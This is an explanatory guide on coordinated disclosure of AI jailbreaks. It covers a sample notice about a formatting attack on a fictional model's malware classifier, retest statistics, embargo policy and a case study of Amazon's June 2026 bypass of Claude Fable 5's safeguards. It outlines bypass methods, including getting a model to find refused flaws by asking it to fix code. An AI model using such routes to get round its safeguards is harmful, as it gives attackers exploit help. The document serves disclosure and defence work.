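> The tester requests no action now unless the agency sees this method in use. A formatting method gets past the malware classifier on Northfield's Heron 3 (version of 14 September 2026). It worked in 34 of 100 attempts, so the true rate is probably between 25% and 44%. It also works on models from two other developers, and both developers have the full report. A malware analyst read four answers and found them correct as far as they went. Nobody has run the code, and the tester cannot tell whether anyone else knows the method. Attempts without a jailbreak succeeded 0 times in 100 on each of two rival models and 4 times in 100 on a third. Northfield received the report on 3 November, reproduced the flaw on 9 November and expects a fix by mid-December. It rates the severity as low because criminals already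 sell similar malware. The tester believes this rating understates the help to beginners, but has not tested the method with any. The tester has no financial interest in Northfield or its competitors and has not asked for payment. The prompt is available to a technical team through a secure channel. The tester asks the agency to keep this notice confidential until 1 February 2027.

Northfield should receive a copy of the notice, unless that would put somebody in danger or interfere with a police investigation. It can then correct mistakes, and it will not first learn of the notice from an official. If the tester later finds an error, or Northfield finishes the repair early, the tester should send every recipient a correction the same day, because someone may still be acting on the first version.

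## Checking the fix and publishing the finding

When a developer announces that it has fixed a jailbreak, the tester should repeat the original test, try reworded versions that the developer has not seen, and count how many legitimate requests the model now refuses. The developer may have blocked only the exact text of the original prompt, in which case reworded versions would still work, or it may have stopped those too by making the model refuse so much that it no longer serves honest customers well.

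### Repeating the original test

The tester should first ask the developer which version of the model contains the fix, and whether the app, the API and any cloud hosts all use that version. Sending hundreds of forbidden requests may trigger an account ban, so it also makes sense to ask for permission or a test account. The retest should use the same requests, settings and standard for success as the original test.

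A few attempts are enough to show that something has changed. The formatting method worked in 34 of 100 attempts on Northfield's fictional Heron 3 model, so twelve failures in a row would be very unlikely if nothing had changed. But Northfield might have applied a stricter filter only to the tester's account, so a colleague should repeat a few attempts from a different account.

Showing that the method now rarely works takes many more attempts. If the method still worked 1% of the time, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees no success in 300 attempts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts.

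A 1% success rate may still be too high. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A fix that blocks all 300 test attempts may therefore still leave a flaw that a patient attacker could exploit in an afternoon.

Real attempts often aren't independent. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, so 300 repetitions amount to little more than one test. Similarly, if the tester uses ten requests thirty times each, 300 failures are strong evidence about those ten requests but weak evidence about others. Even if the method fails on all ten and they were chosen randomly, it could still, at the same level of confidence, work on a quarter of such requests.

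The attacker's attempts may not be independent either. Suppose one wording in a hundred always works and the rest never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of ever succeeding. One who picks a wording at random each time has a 63% chance. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better, and one whose account the developer closes after 20 attempts will do worse.

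### Holding back some of the wordings

To find out whether the developer repaired the weakness or only blocked the examples in the report, the tester needs examples that were not in the report. Transluce reserves the right to withhold some attack strings for this purpose. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, similarly keeps some of its test questions entirely private and checks whether models perform differently on those than on the rest. It gives developers only summary statistics so that they can't tune a model to particular questions.

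Suppose the tester wrote 30 versions of the Heron 3 prompt before reporting it, sent Northfield 20 and held back 10 chosen at random. After the fix, the 20 versions that Northfield received fail in all 300 attempts. The other 10, tried 30 times each, succeed 24 times in total, and all 24 successes come from two wordings. The average success rate for the 10 is 8%, but those two wordings work 40% of the time. Northfield has blocked most of the method, but an attacker who found either wording would succeed about as often as with the original prompt before the fix.

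The tester must choose which versions of the jailbreak to hold back at random, because holding back the strongest ones would make almost any fix look bad. Holding versions back also leaves Northfield with fewer examples for training its classifier. The tester should say in the report that some versions are missing, and hand over any that still work after the fix. Those versions can't then be used to test the next fix, so the tester will have to write new ones. If attackers are already using the jailbreak, the tester should give the developer every version immediately.

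### Counting refused legitimate requests

The tester should run a set of legitimate requests before the fix arrives, because the old version may be unavailable afterwards. The set should include ordinary questions close to the forbidden subject and harmless requests written in the style of the jailbreak.

For Heron 3, that might mean 400 ordinary questions about computer security and 100 harmless requests in the unusual format. Suppose the old version refused 10 of the 500 and the new one refuses 30, 22 of them in the unusual format. Northfield has then mostly taught its classifier to reject the format. That inconveniences people who use the format for honest work, and an attacker may get around the classifier by using another format.

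When Claude Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the user receives a notice and an answer from an older model, so the tester should count these cases separately from refusals. Any quick fix will probably increase refusals somewhat. Anthropic acknowledged such an increase after it repaired the flaw that Amazon reported in June 2026. An increase from 2% to 6% might be acceptable if the fix stops a jailbreak that helps with nerve agents, but not if it stops one that produces mediocre phishing emails.

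### How long the embargo should last

Transluce generally publishes within 60 days of telling the developer. The custom in software has been 90 days, but the organisations that follow it are shortening the period.

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that Google's Project Zero was replacing its rule, which gave developers 90 days to repair a flaw and users another 30 days to install the repair. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. AI helps attackers find flaws faster and makes it more likely that several people will find the same one. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details while users install the patch creates a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero now finds several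 flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate over each one.

Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the disclosure period for flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software. IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the change to AI weakening two assumptions behind the 90-day period: that a flaw could stay private for a long time and that other researchers were unlikely to find it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives the details and also allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress.

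OpenAI has so far drawn the opposite conclusion from the same trend. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves disclosure dates open by default, because the company expects AI to find more complex bugs that take longer to fix properly. OpenAI may still publish without consent if, for example, the recipient does not respond or attackers are using the flaw.

| Organisation | Flaws covered | Usual limit | If attackers are using the flaw |
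|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Security vulnerabilities in public AI systems | 60 days, or longer by agreement | No separate limit |
| Project Zero | Other companies' software, and Google's own | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | 7 days under the 90-day rule |
| Anthropic | Other people's software | 90 days, or for reports from January 2027, 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest | 7 days |
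| OpenAI | Other people's software | None | May publish without consent |

The Anthropic and OpenAI policies do not apply to jailbreaks of the companies' own models. A tester who finds a jailbreak in Claude can't hold Anthropic to 30 days and has to agree on a date with the company.

The risk of rediscovery also applies to AI models. If the chance of somebody else finding a jailbreak were 10% a month, it would be 27% over three months. The argument about patches mostly doesn't apply, because when a developer fixes a model on its own servers, customers have nothing to install and attackers have no patch to study. The tester therefore doesn't need to add 30 days for installation. But a serious jailbreak can take months to fix, as the UK AI Security Institute's work with OpenAI in 2025 showed.

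Sixty days seems a sensible default wait before a public warning, or a week or less if attackers are using the method. The tester can describe the method later, or not at all. The 90 days proposed for Heron 3 is at the long end of current practice and defensible mainly because three developers have to make repairs.

A tester can also announce that a finding exists before the embargo ends. Willis (2025) describes a trial in which Project Zero names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting. For a jailbreak, the notice should leave out the subject and technique, since "formatting attack on Heron 3's malware classifier" would tell attackers where to look. The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the report, as Anthropic does for software flaws it has not yet revealed, and use it later to prove that they had the finding when they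 published the hash. They should add random text to the report before hashing it, or somebody could guess its contents and check the guess against the hash.

### Deadlines for flaws that nobody can fully fix

Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If so, the developer can't meet a deadline for a complete fix, and the two sides need to agree at the start what will count as fixed. For Heron 3, they might agree that the jailbreak must succeed less than 1% of the time on wordings Northfield has not seen, and that the refusal rate for legitimate requests can rise by no more than one percentage point.

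A deadline can still force decisions. By day 60, a developer can usually have trained a classifier on the known examples, started monitoring accounts for use of the method, restricted the riskiest features and told business customers what remains unfixed. Without a deadline, it could cite the research problem as a reason to say nothing for years.

Volunteers who maintain free software cannot repair thousands of flaws just because somebody has set a deadline. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. That share will rise, since many of the reports were probably recent. Still, publishing full details of every unpatched flaw at the deadline would mainly put the software's users at risk. A tester who has found a jailbreak can do better by publishing the warning on time and withholding the method.

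If the developer has done what it can by day 20, waiting another 40 days may achieve nothing. For behavioural flaws such as flattery, Transluce considers whether the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, whether the company is likely to act during the embargo, and whether publication would help people choose safer products without helping attackers much. These questions also suit jailbreaks that can't be fixed.

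### What to publish

Most of what the public needs to know about a jailbreak can appear without the prompt.

| Information | Publish it? | Heron 3 example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and kind of flaw | In nearly all cases | A jailbreak that gets help with malware |
| Affected versions | In nearly all cases | Heron 3 before the December fix, and two other developers' models, with the access routes tested |
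| Severity | In nearly all cases | The score on each axis, the date of the baseline test, and Northfield's own grade |
| Test results | In nearly all cases | 34 of 100 attempts before the fix and 0 of 300 after it, with 24 of 300 on unseen wordings, plus the change in refusals |
| Response and dates | In nearly all cases | Reported 3 November, reproduced 9 November, first fix in December |
| Method | In part | Unusual formatting gets past a classifier, without naming the format |
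| Working prompt | Rarely | Available to vetted researchers |
| Dangerous output | Almost never | A description of what the malware would do |

The two wordings that still work in the example should go to Northfield before the notice appears, and the notice should make clear that the fix is incomplete. Otherwise a customer may read "0 of 300" and conclude that Heron 3 is safe.

Testers already know the prompt that exposes the flaw, so they find it hard to judge how much of the method to describe. They can give the draft to a trusted colleague who has never seen the prompt and ask them to rebuild it from the draft in two hours. If the colleague succeeds, the draft reveals too much.

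Readers also need to know what the tester left out. SecureBio states whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions. It shows developers its reports before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, but it does not let them remove unfavourable results. It also publishes corrections. Independent testers can adopt all these rules without special access. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds that evaluators should explain why they ran a test and which contexts its results apply to. For instance, a result from testing a model directly through its programming interface may not hold for a hospital's chatbot with its own filters.

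### The case for publishing more, and for publishing less

The best reason to publish a working prompt is that it lets others replicate the finding. Without the prompt, outsiders have to trust either the tester, who may want publicity, or the developer, who holds the logs and may want to downplay the flaw. Researchers who build defences also need real examples to test them on.

Publication puts pressure on developers too. A company can ignore a private report, as xAI apparently did with Barton-Cooper's, but it can hardly ignore a published prompt that any journalist can try. A working prompt also warns users much more convincingly than a severity score. A school that sees its own chatbot explain how to make a bomb will probably switch it off that day. Criminals may also have the method already, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. In that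 case, secrecy may only hide the prompt from people who would defend against it.

The main argument for publishing less is that most readers can do nothing with a jailbreak prompt except use it. Before the fix, anyone can paste it in. Afterwards, it may still work with small changes, on another company's model, or for years on downloaded weights. Publication can also spoil later tests, because a future model may learn to refuse the published examples during training and look safer than it is. UK AISI, summarising the Canadian institute's advice, gives both misuse and data contamination as reasons to withhold details of jailbreaks.

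For jailbreaks that help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, publishing less is the better default, because a tester can get most of the benefits of publication in other ways. A second evaluator or a government institute can repeat the test privately and publish the result. The tester can also publish a dated account of the company's silence to put pressure on it, and a list of affected versions to warn its customers. If the company still does nothing, releasing the prompt would mostly harm people who had no part in the company's decision.

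However, when the output is harmless or already public, such as the text of *Frankenstein*, the tester can publish everything once the embargo ends and let others check the work.

### Writing the policy in advance

A developer is less likely to take a publication date as a threat if the tester announced its rule for setting the date before finding the flaw. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 of the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard obliges evaluators to publish a responsible disclosure policy and follow it for vulnerabilities they discover in independent evaluations. The forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations that Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* dates the standard to 4 December 2025, and Transluce's own policy is dated August 2026.

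An evaluator could meet the requirement with a poor policy, but publishing one still lets outsiders see whether the evaluator treats a company that funds it more gently than one that doesn't. A policy cannot override a confidentiality agreement, and Transluce warns that agreements for privileged access may prevent it from following its usual practice. AEF-1 doesn't bind freelance testers, but a half-page policy on a personal website would serve the same purpose. The policy should state how long the embargo lasts, what would justify changing it, and what kinds of detail the tester never publishes.

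### When the developer is silent, disputes the finding or makes threats

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. If a small company doesn't reply to a report, it may therefore be because nobody there knows what to do with it.

Software security practice offers a reasonable timetable. HiddenLayer, an AI security firm, considers a vendor unresponsive if it has not acknowledged a report within 15 days, and publishes after 45 days. Anthropic also waits 15 days, down from 30, before it turns to an outside coordinator. A tester who finds a jailbreak can follow the same timetable, as long as the notice published on day 45 leaves out the prompt. If the jailbreak produces accurate help with weapons, the tester should tell a coordinator and an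 authority much sooner.

If the developer disputes the finding, the tester should find out which part it disputes. A dispute about whether the prompt works needs a joint test, while one about uplift needs a new baseline test or an outside expert. When Anthropic reports a flaw in somebody else's software, it generally accepts the maintainer's view of the severity unless it has credible evidence of an attack. That is sensible for volunteers who know their own code, but too generous to a company judging its own safeguards. If the tester and developer still disagree at the deadline, the tester should publish both grades and quote the developer's reasons in full.

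A tester who receives a legal threat should stop testing, save every message and speak to a lawyer before replying. A coordinator can take over contact with the company, and may be able to publish the warning without naming the tester. Giving in quietly leaves users unprotected, but posting the prompt in revenge is worse for them and would probably forfeit any safe harbour. Companies also have reasons to avoid making threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn of what can happen when vendors overreach with legal threats or break their promises, citing an independent researcher who published six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

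### Leaks and public claims

If a working prompt leaks, the embargo no longer protects anyone from people who have seen it. The tester should tell every recipient within hours, and the developers should block the leaked text at once, even if a better fix will take weeks. The public warning should come out the same day. Neither side should confirm that a prompt circulating online is genuine until the developers have blocked it, because confirmation would save attackers from having to test it. If only a rumour has leaked, a short statement that a report exists and a repair is under way may be enough to preserve the embargo.

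Sometimes a tester's first step is to make the claim public. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous tester well known for jailbreaks, announced on X that they had "liberated" the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what Pliny presented as the model's system prompt. Pliny credited a technique that used several AI agents. The article mentions no earlier report to Anthropic.

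Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, a weakness of nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. It also said the examples were either another model's answers or public information. Anthropic then described a wider review of recent use, in which it found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

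Part of the dispute is about the word "jailbreak". Getting a model to answer after it has refused is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if the output is harmless, so Pliny may have been right to call it one and Anthropic may have been right about the danger. The rest of the dispute is about evidence, because screenshots do not prove which model answered, how often the method worked or whether a search engine would have given the same information.

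Others made firmer claims than the evidence supported. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, stated as fact that users had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* blamed Pliny's post for the government order that took the model offline, although Anthropic traces the order to Amazon's report. 0DIN also counted 11 working jailbreaks of Fable 5, compared with 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. These counts suggest that Pliny's basic claim was plausible and that the newer model was much harder to jailbreak. But 0DIN sells tools for finding jailbreaks, and a count of working jailbreaks does not show how many give dangerous help.

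Pliny could have given Anthropic the request identifiers and prompts privately, asked an independent evaluator to repeat the test, and posted the same claim a few weeks later with supporting evidence. Anthropic could have let an outside evaluator examine the disputed answers and the matching logs. A developer should treat a public claim as a report even when it dislikes how the claim was made, and reply with the number of examples it checked, the versions that produced them and the results of its baseline test. Journalists who cover such a claim can ask both sides for the same facts, and should not publish the prompt.

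## The Amazon report on Claude Fable 5, June 2026

In the same week that Pliny posted screenshots of Claude Fable 5, researchers at Amazon privately tested the model, found a way around one of its safeguards, and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the finding with the US government. The next day, the government restricted access so tightly that Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. CNAS describes this as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model. Much of what the public knows comes from anonymous sources close to one side or the other, whose accounts conflict.

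### From release to restoration

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It limited Mythos 5 to selected organisations in Project Glasswing because it considered that version better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards.

The order of 12 June was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. US rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for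 everyone. Its other models stayed online.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 9 to 11 June | Amazon's researchers test Fable 5 and notify Anthropic (exact date unclear) |
| 11 June | Jassy discusses the finding with White House officials, then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| 12 June | Officials ask Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5. The export control letter arrives at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and both models are offline by 10 pm |
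| 13 to 16 June | Calls and meetings in Washington end without agreement |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the order, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the first weekend's calls, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic also sent technical staff to Washington, including Nicholas Carlini, who had helped extract ChatGPT's training data in 2023.

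### What Amazon's researchers found

The fullest public description of Amazon's paper comes from Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on disclosure and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic gave her the paper privately and asked for her opinion. Her account, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, describes tests on open-source code with flaws already in the CVE catalogue and on new code with flaws the researchers had planted. The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code. They turned the output into scripts that test whether the patches work, which took several manual steps.

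The planted flaws were a sensible check, since they could not have been in any model's training data. But neither kind of flaw shows how well the technique would work on undiscovered flaws, which are the most valuable to an attacker.

Others described the scripts in more alarming terms. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that Amazon's concern centred on "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw can be exploited. Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June that Fable 5 had in one case written code demonstrating an exploit. That code may be the same as the scripts. A script can confirm that a patch works by attempting the attack and failing, and the same script would succeed on an unpatched machine.

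Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the repair. A model that refused to repair insecure code would be less useful to them. But Fable 5 refused to look for the flaws, then revealed where they were in response to a different request. In *‘Fix this code’*, Kahn (2026) points out that an attacker could use the patches in the same way. So the safeguard failed to do what Anthropic had set it to do, even if Anthropic had set it too strictly.

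Anthropic chose Moussouris to review the paper, and she argues in her post for lifting the controls, so she is not neutral. But her description of the tests is specific and compatible with both Anthropic's later account and what Axios heard from people who knew Amazon's concerns.

### Whether Jassy volunteered the finding

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two people familiar with Amazon who said that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did the same day. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

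Both versions could be true if officials had asked for general feedback earlier and Jassy then raised this particular finding himself. Amazon said publicly that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that it does not share details of such discussions. This suggests that officials asked for Amazon's advice but doesn't confirm it.

According to a Reuters source in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week. CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, but does not name them.

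Whether the government asked for Amazon's opinion affects how one judges the company. If it did, Amazon had a good reason to answer promptly. If Jassy volunteered the finding, the head of a company with several interests in the outcome took it to a cabinet member two days after the model's release.

### How much time and evidence Anthropic had

A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to act, and that the government had not previously told it that Fable 5 was a national security threat. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down.

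The 24 hours probably began with Jassy's conversations on Thursday. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), the Politico report that NDTV summarised, places the tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Friday. Herrera and Nolan date the government's demand to the same day. Several hours of calls, including a 90-minute ultimatum, would fit most of what both sides say and would have given Anthropic less than a day.

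Anthropic knew that export controls were possible. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened to impose them a couple of weeks earlier, in a dispute over which foreign organisations could use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had cut off the organisation at issue without needing a threat. Either way, the dispute gave Anthropic no warning about a jailbreak of Fable 5.

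Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had provided only "verbal evidence". Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but it had to guess whether the officials meant the same finding. The officials thought they had "proof", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. It is unclear whether they had read Amazon's paper by then or only heard about it.

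### Whether Anthropic refused to cooperate

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic at first said it would do nothing because the problem was not real. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

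The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and Anthropic left Fable 5 online until the order arrived. The new classifier that eventually blocked the technique took more than two weeks of work with the government and other partners, so Anthropic could hardly have delivered it in 90 minutes. It could have withdrawn the model for the weekend but evidently chose not to. Officials may fairly call that a refusal to withdraw Fable 5, but it does not show that Anthropic refused to fix the model.

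### The administration's case for acting

Anthropic had repeatedly described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release, so the case for letting the public use Fable 5 depended on its safeguards. Amazon, which both Anthropic and the government trusted, then reported that it had bypassed one of them. An official who believed both claims had a reason to act before criminals found the same method. Nolan cites an administration official who said other companies' models did not pose the same risk because none was more capable than Mythos.

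Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. One told Axios that the company knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports a similar complaint about how Anthropic responded to the government's concerns.

The charge of recklessness is hard to reconcile with the events before the release. Anthropic says the US government and the UK's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards, in an effort that took thousands of hours in total. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic had also said at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's published document about the model,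 AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. Amazon's finding should therefore not have surprised anyone who had read that document.

Jailbreaks may not have been the government's main concern. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who attributed the order partly to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this with it. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before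 Fable 5 came out.

The order's terms fit this concern better than a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to keep the model online for citizens, the order would not have stopped an American criminal from using Amazon's technique. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. The letter cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick again referred to "diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls.

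Jassy's call may therefore have given officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted. Officials were also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, although a White House official denied that the two were connected. One case with so many possible causes cannot show how a government would treat the same report about a company it trusted.

### What other models could do

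Anthropic gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the single exploit could produce the same demonstration, including the weakest, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model that had been available for months.

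In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass, which makes the comparison fair in that respect. But Anthropic did not say how many attempts each model needed, how much help each received or whether they all had the same starting material.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, spoke to technical staff involved in the dispute and told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. He organised an open letter to the government signed by nearly 150 security professionals. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that restricting them would hurt defenders. AI Village says in *On Fable and Export Controls* that it helped draft the letter and signed it on 14 June.

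The letter is useful evidence that experienced defenders already did this kind of work with other models. It is weaker evidence about Amazon's tests, because most of the signatories had not read the paper. Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

Anthropic's rules complicate its claim that the finding involved only routine defensive work. Those rules count fixing simple or known flaws as benign, but Anthropic also intends the classifiers to block exploit writing. The single demonstration seems closer to exploit writing, although it involved a simple flaw.

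Anthropic measured what Amazon's prompts had produced, while officials seem to have worried about what the underlying model could produce if the same technique worked on harder tasks. A tester could settle this by checking whether the technique gets Fable 5 to find flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models cannot. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it does not describe such a test.

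### Applying the severity scale

The rating on Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale depends almost entirely on whether other models could do the same work. The table shows the rating first using Anthropic's test results, then assuming every other tool had failed.

| Axis | Other models can match the output | No other tool can match the output |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, so scoring stops at CJS-0 | Above zero, and high if the output would help experts |
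| Breadth | No score | Fairly low, since it worked on several flaws but only one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | No score | Moderate, since the requests were simple but the scripts took several manual steps |
| Discoverability | No score | Zero while Amazon kept the technique confidential, and high after it became public |

The technique would have become easier to discover within days. Anthropic summarised it in one sentence of its statement on 12 June, and by 15 June Moussouris, the reviewer Anthropic had chosen, had published the gist of the prompts. These disclosures did little harm to Fable 5 because the model was offline. But if the technique had also unlocked dangerous help from another company's model, Anthropic and Moussouris would have ended the embargo for everyone.

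A grader might also give capability gain a low score instead of zero if Fable 5 did the work much faster or more reliably than other models. Anthropic's published results show only whether the other models could do it. Any score above zero would make the remaining axes relevant.

Anthropic led the drafting of the scale after the event, with Amazon among its partners, and the rule that stops scoring at zero produces the result Anthropic had argued for. That is a reason to check the baseline carefully, but the rule is not obviously self-serving. The criteria CNAS published on 26 June, before the scale appeared, also treat a jailbreak as less serious if it unlocks only what people can already get. Unlike Anthropic's scale, the CNAS criteria do not end the assessment on that basis alone. They also cover how widely the jailbreak works, how many people can reproduce it, and whether it works in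 long autonomous tasks or only in a single exchange.

### How Amazon handled the report

Amazon was right to tell Anthropic first, as Herrera and Nolan report it did. But Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent, so Anthropic had very little time to reproduce the finding, run a baseline test or propose a repair. The technique helped mainly with known or planted flaws, and there was no public evidence of misuse, so Amazon could reasonably have given Anthropic another week.

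Amazon's commercial interests were a good reason to tell Anthropic and the government at the same time. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, offers Claude to its cloud customers and sells competing models. If Fable 5 went offline, Amazon would have lost money as an investor and host, but might have gained as a competitor. These interests conflict, so they do not show what Jassy wanted, and it is unclear whether he expected export controls.

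The weaker part of Amazon's approach was how it told the government, because a conversation between a chief executive and the Treasury Secretary is a poor way to convey a technical finding. Jassy reportedly stressed that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers, yet the government restricted only Anthropic's. A one-page notice to CAISI, with a baseline comparison and a copy to Anthropic, would have made this concern much harder to overlook. It would also have allowed Anthropic to respond before the order arrived.

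### Whether the government's response was proportionate

If the jailbreak was the reason for the order, the order was out of proportion to the public evidence. It took two models away from legitimate users, including defenders who were using Mythos 5 to repair their own software. According to Anthropic, several models that stayed online could do what Amazon had shown. The order also applied to citizens of allied countries. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California who studies export controls, told Reuters that it barred even British and Canadian staff at Anthropic from their own research.

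Anthropic argued that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers would have to stop releasing new ones. That follows if every current model has such jailbreaks, as Anthropic and many security experts believe. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

In the government's defence, officials had to decide quickly about a model whose developer had warned of its dangers, and a shutdown is easier to reverse than a major cyberattack. They may also have had secret intelligence about foreign access. A pause of a few days while CAISI reproduced the finding would have been defensible on those grounds. A 90-minute ultimatum followed by a licence requirement that did not explain the specific concern is harder to defend.

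The legal basis was also uncertain. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because the legal powers behind it were not designed for public AI systems used over the internet. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask what technical tests supported the order, whether the department had judged other models by the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

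Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He acknowledged that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said none was necessary. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. His answer does not establish whether CAISI had reproduced Amazon's finding before 12 June, which would be the most important fact in judging the government's decision.

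### What the repair achieved

Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the answers that still got through lacked the detail an attacker would need. The suspension lasted less than three weeks, which is short compared with the three months that AISI and OpenAI spent improving biological safeguards in 2025. But Anthropic was blocking one narrow technique, and the 99% applies only to that. Anthropic gave no result for reworded versions that its engineers had not seen.

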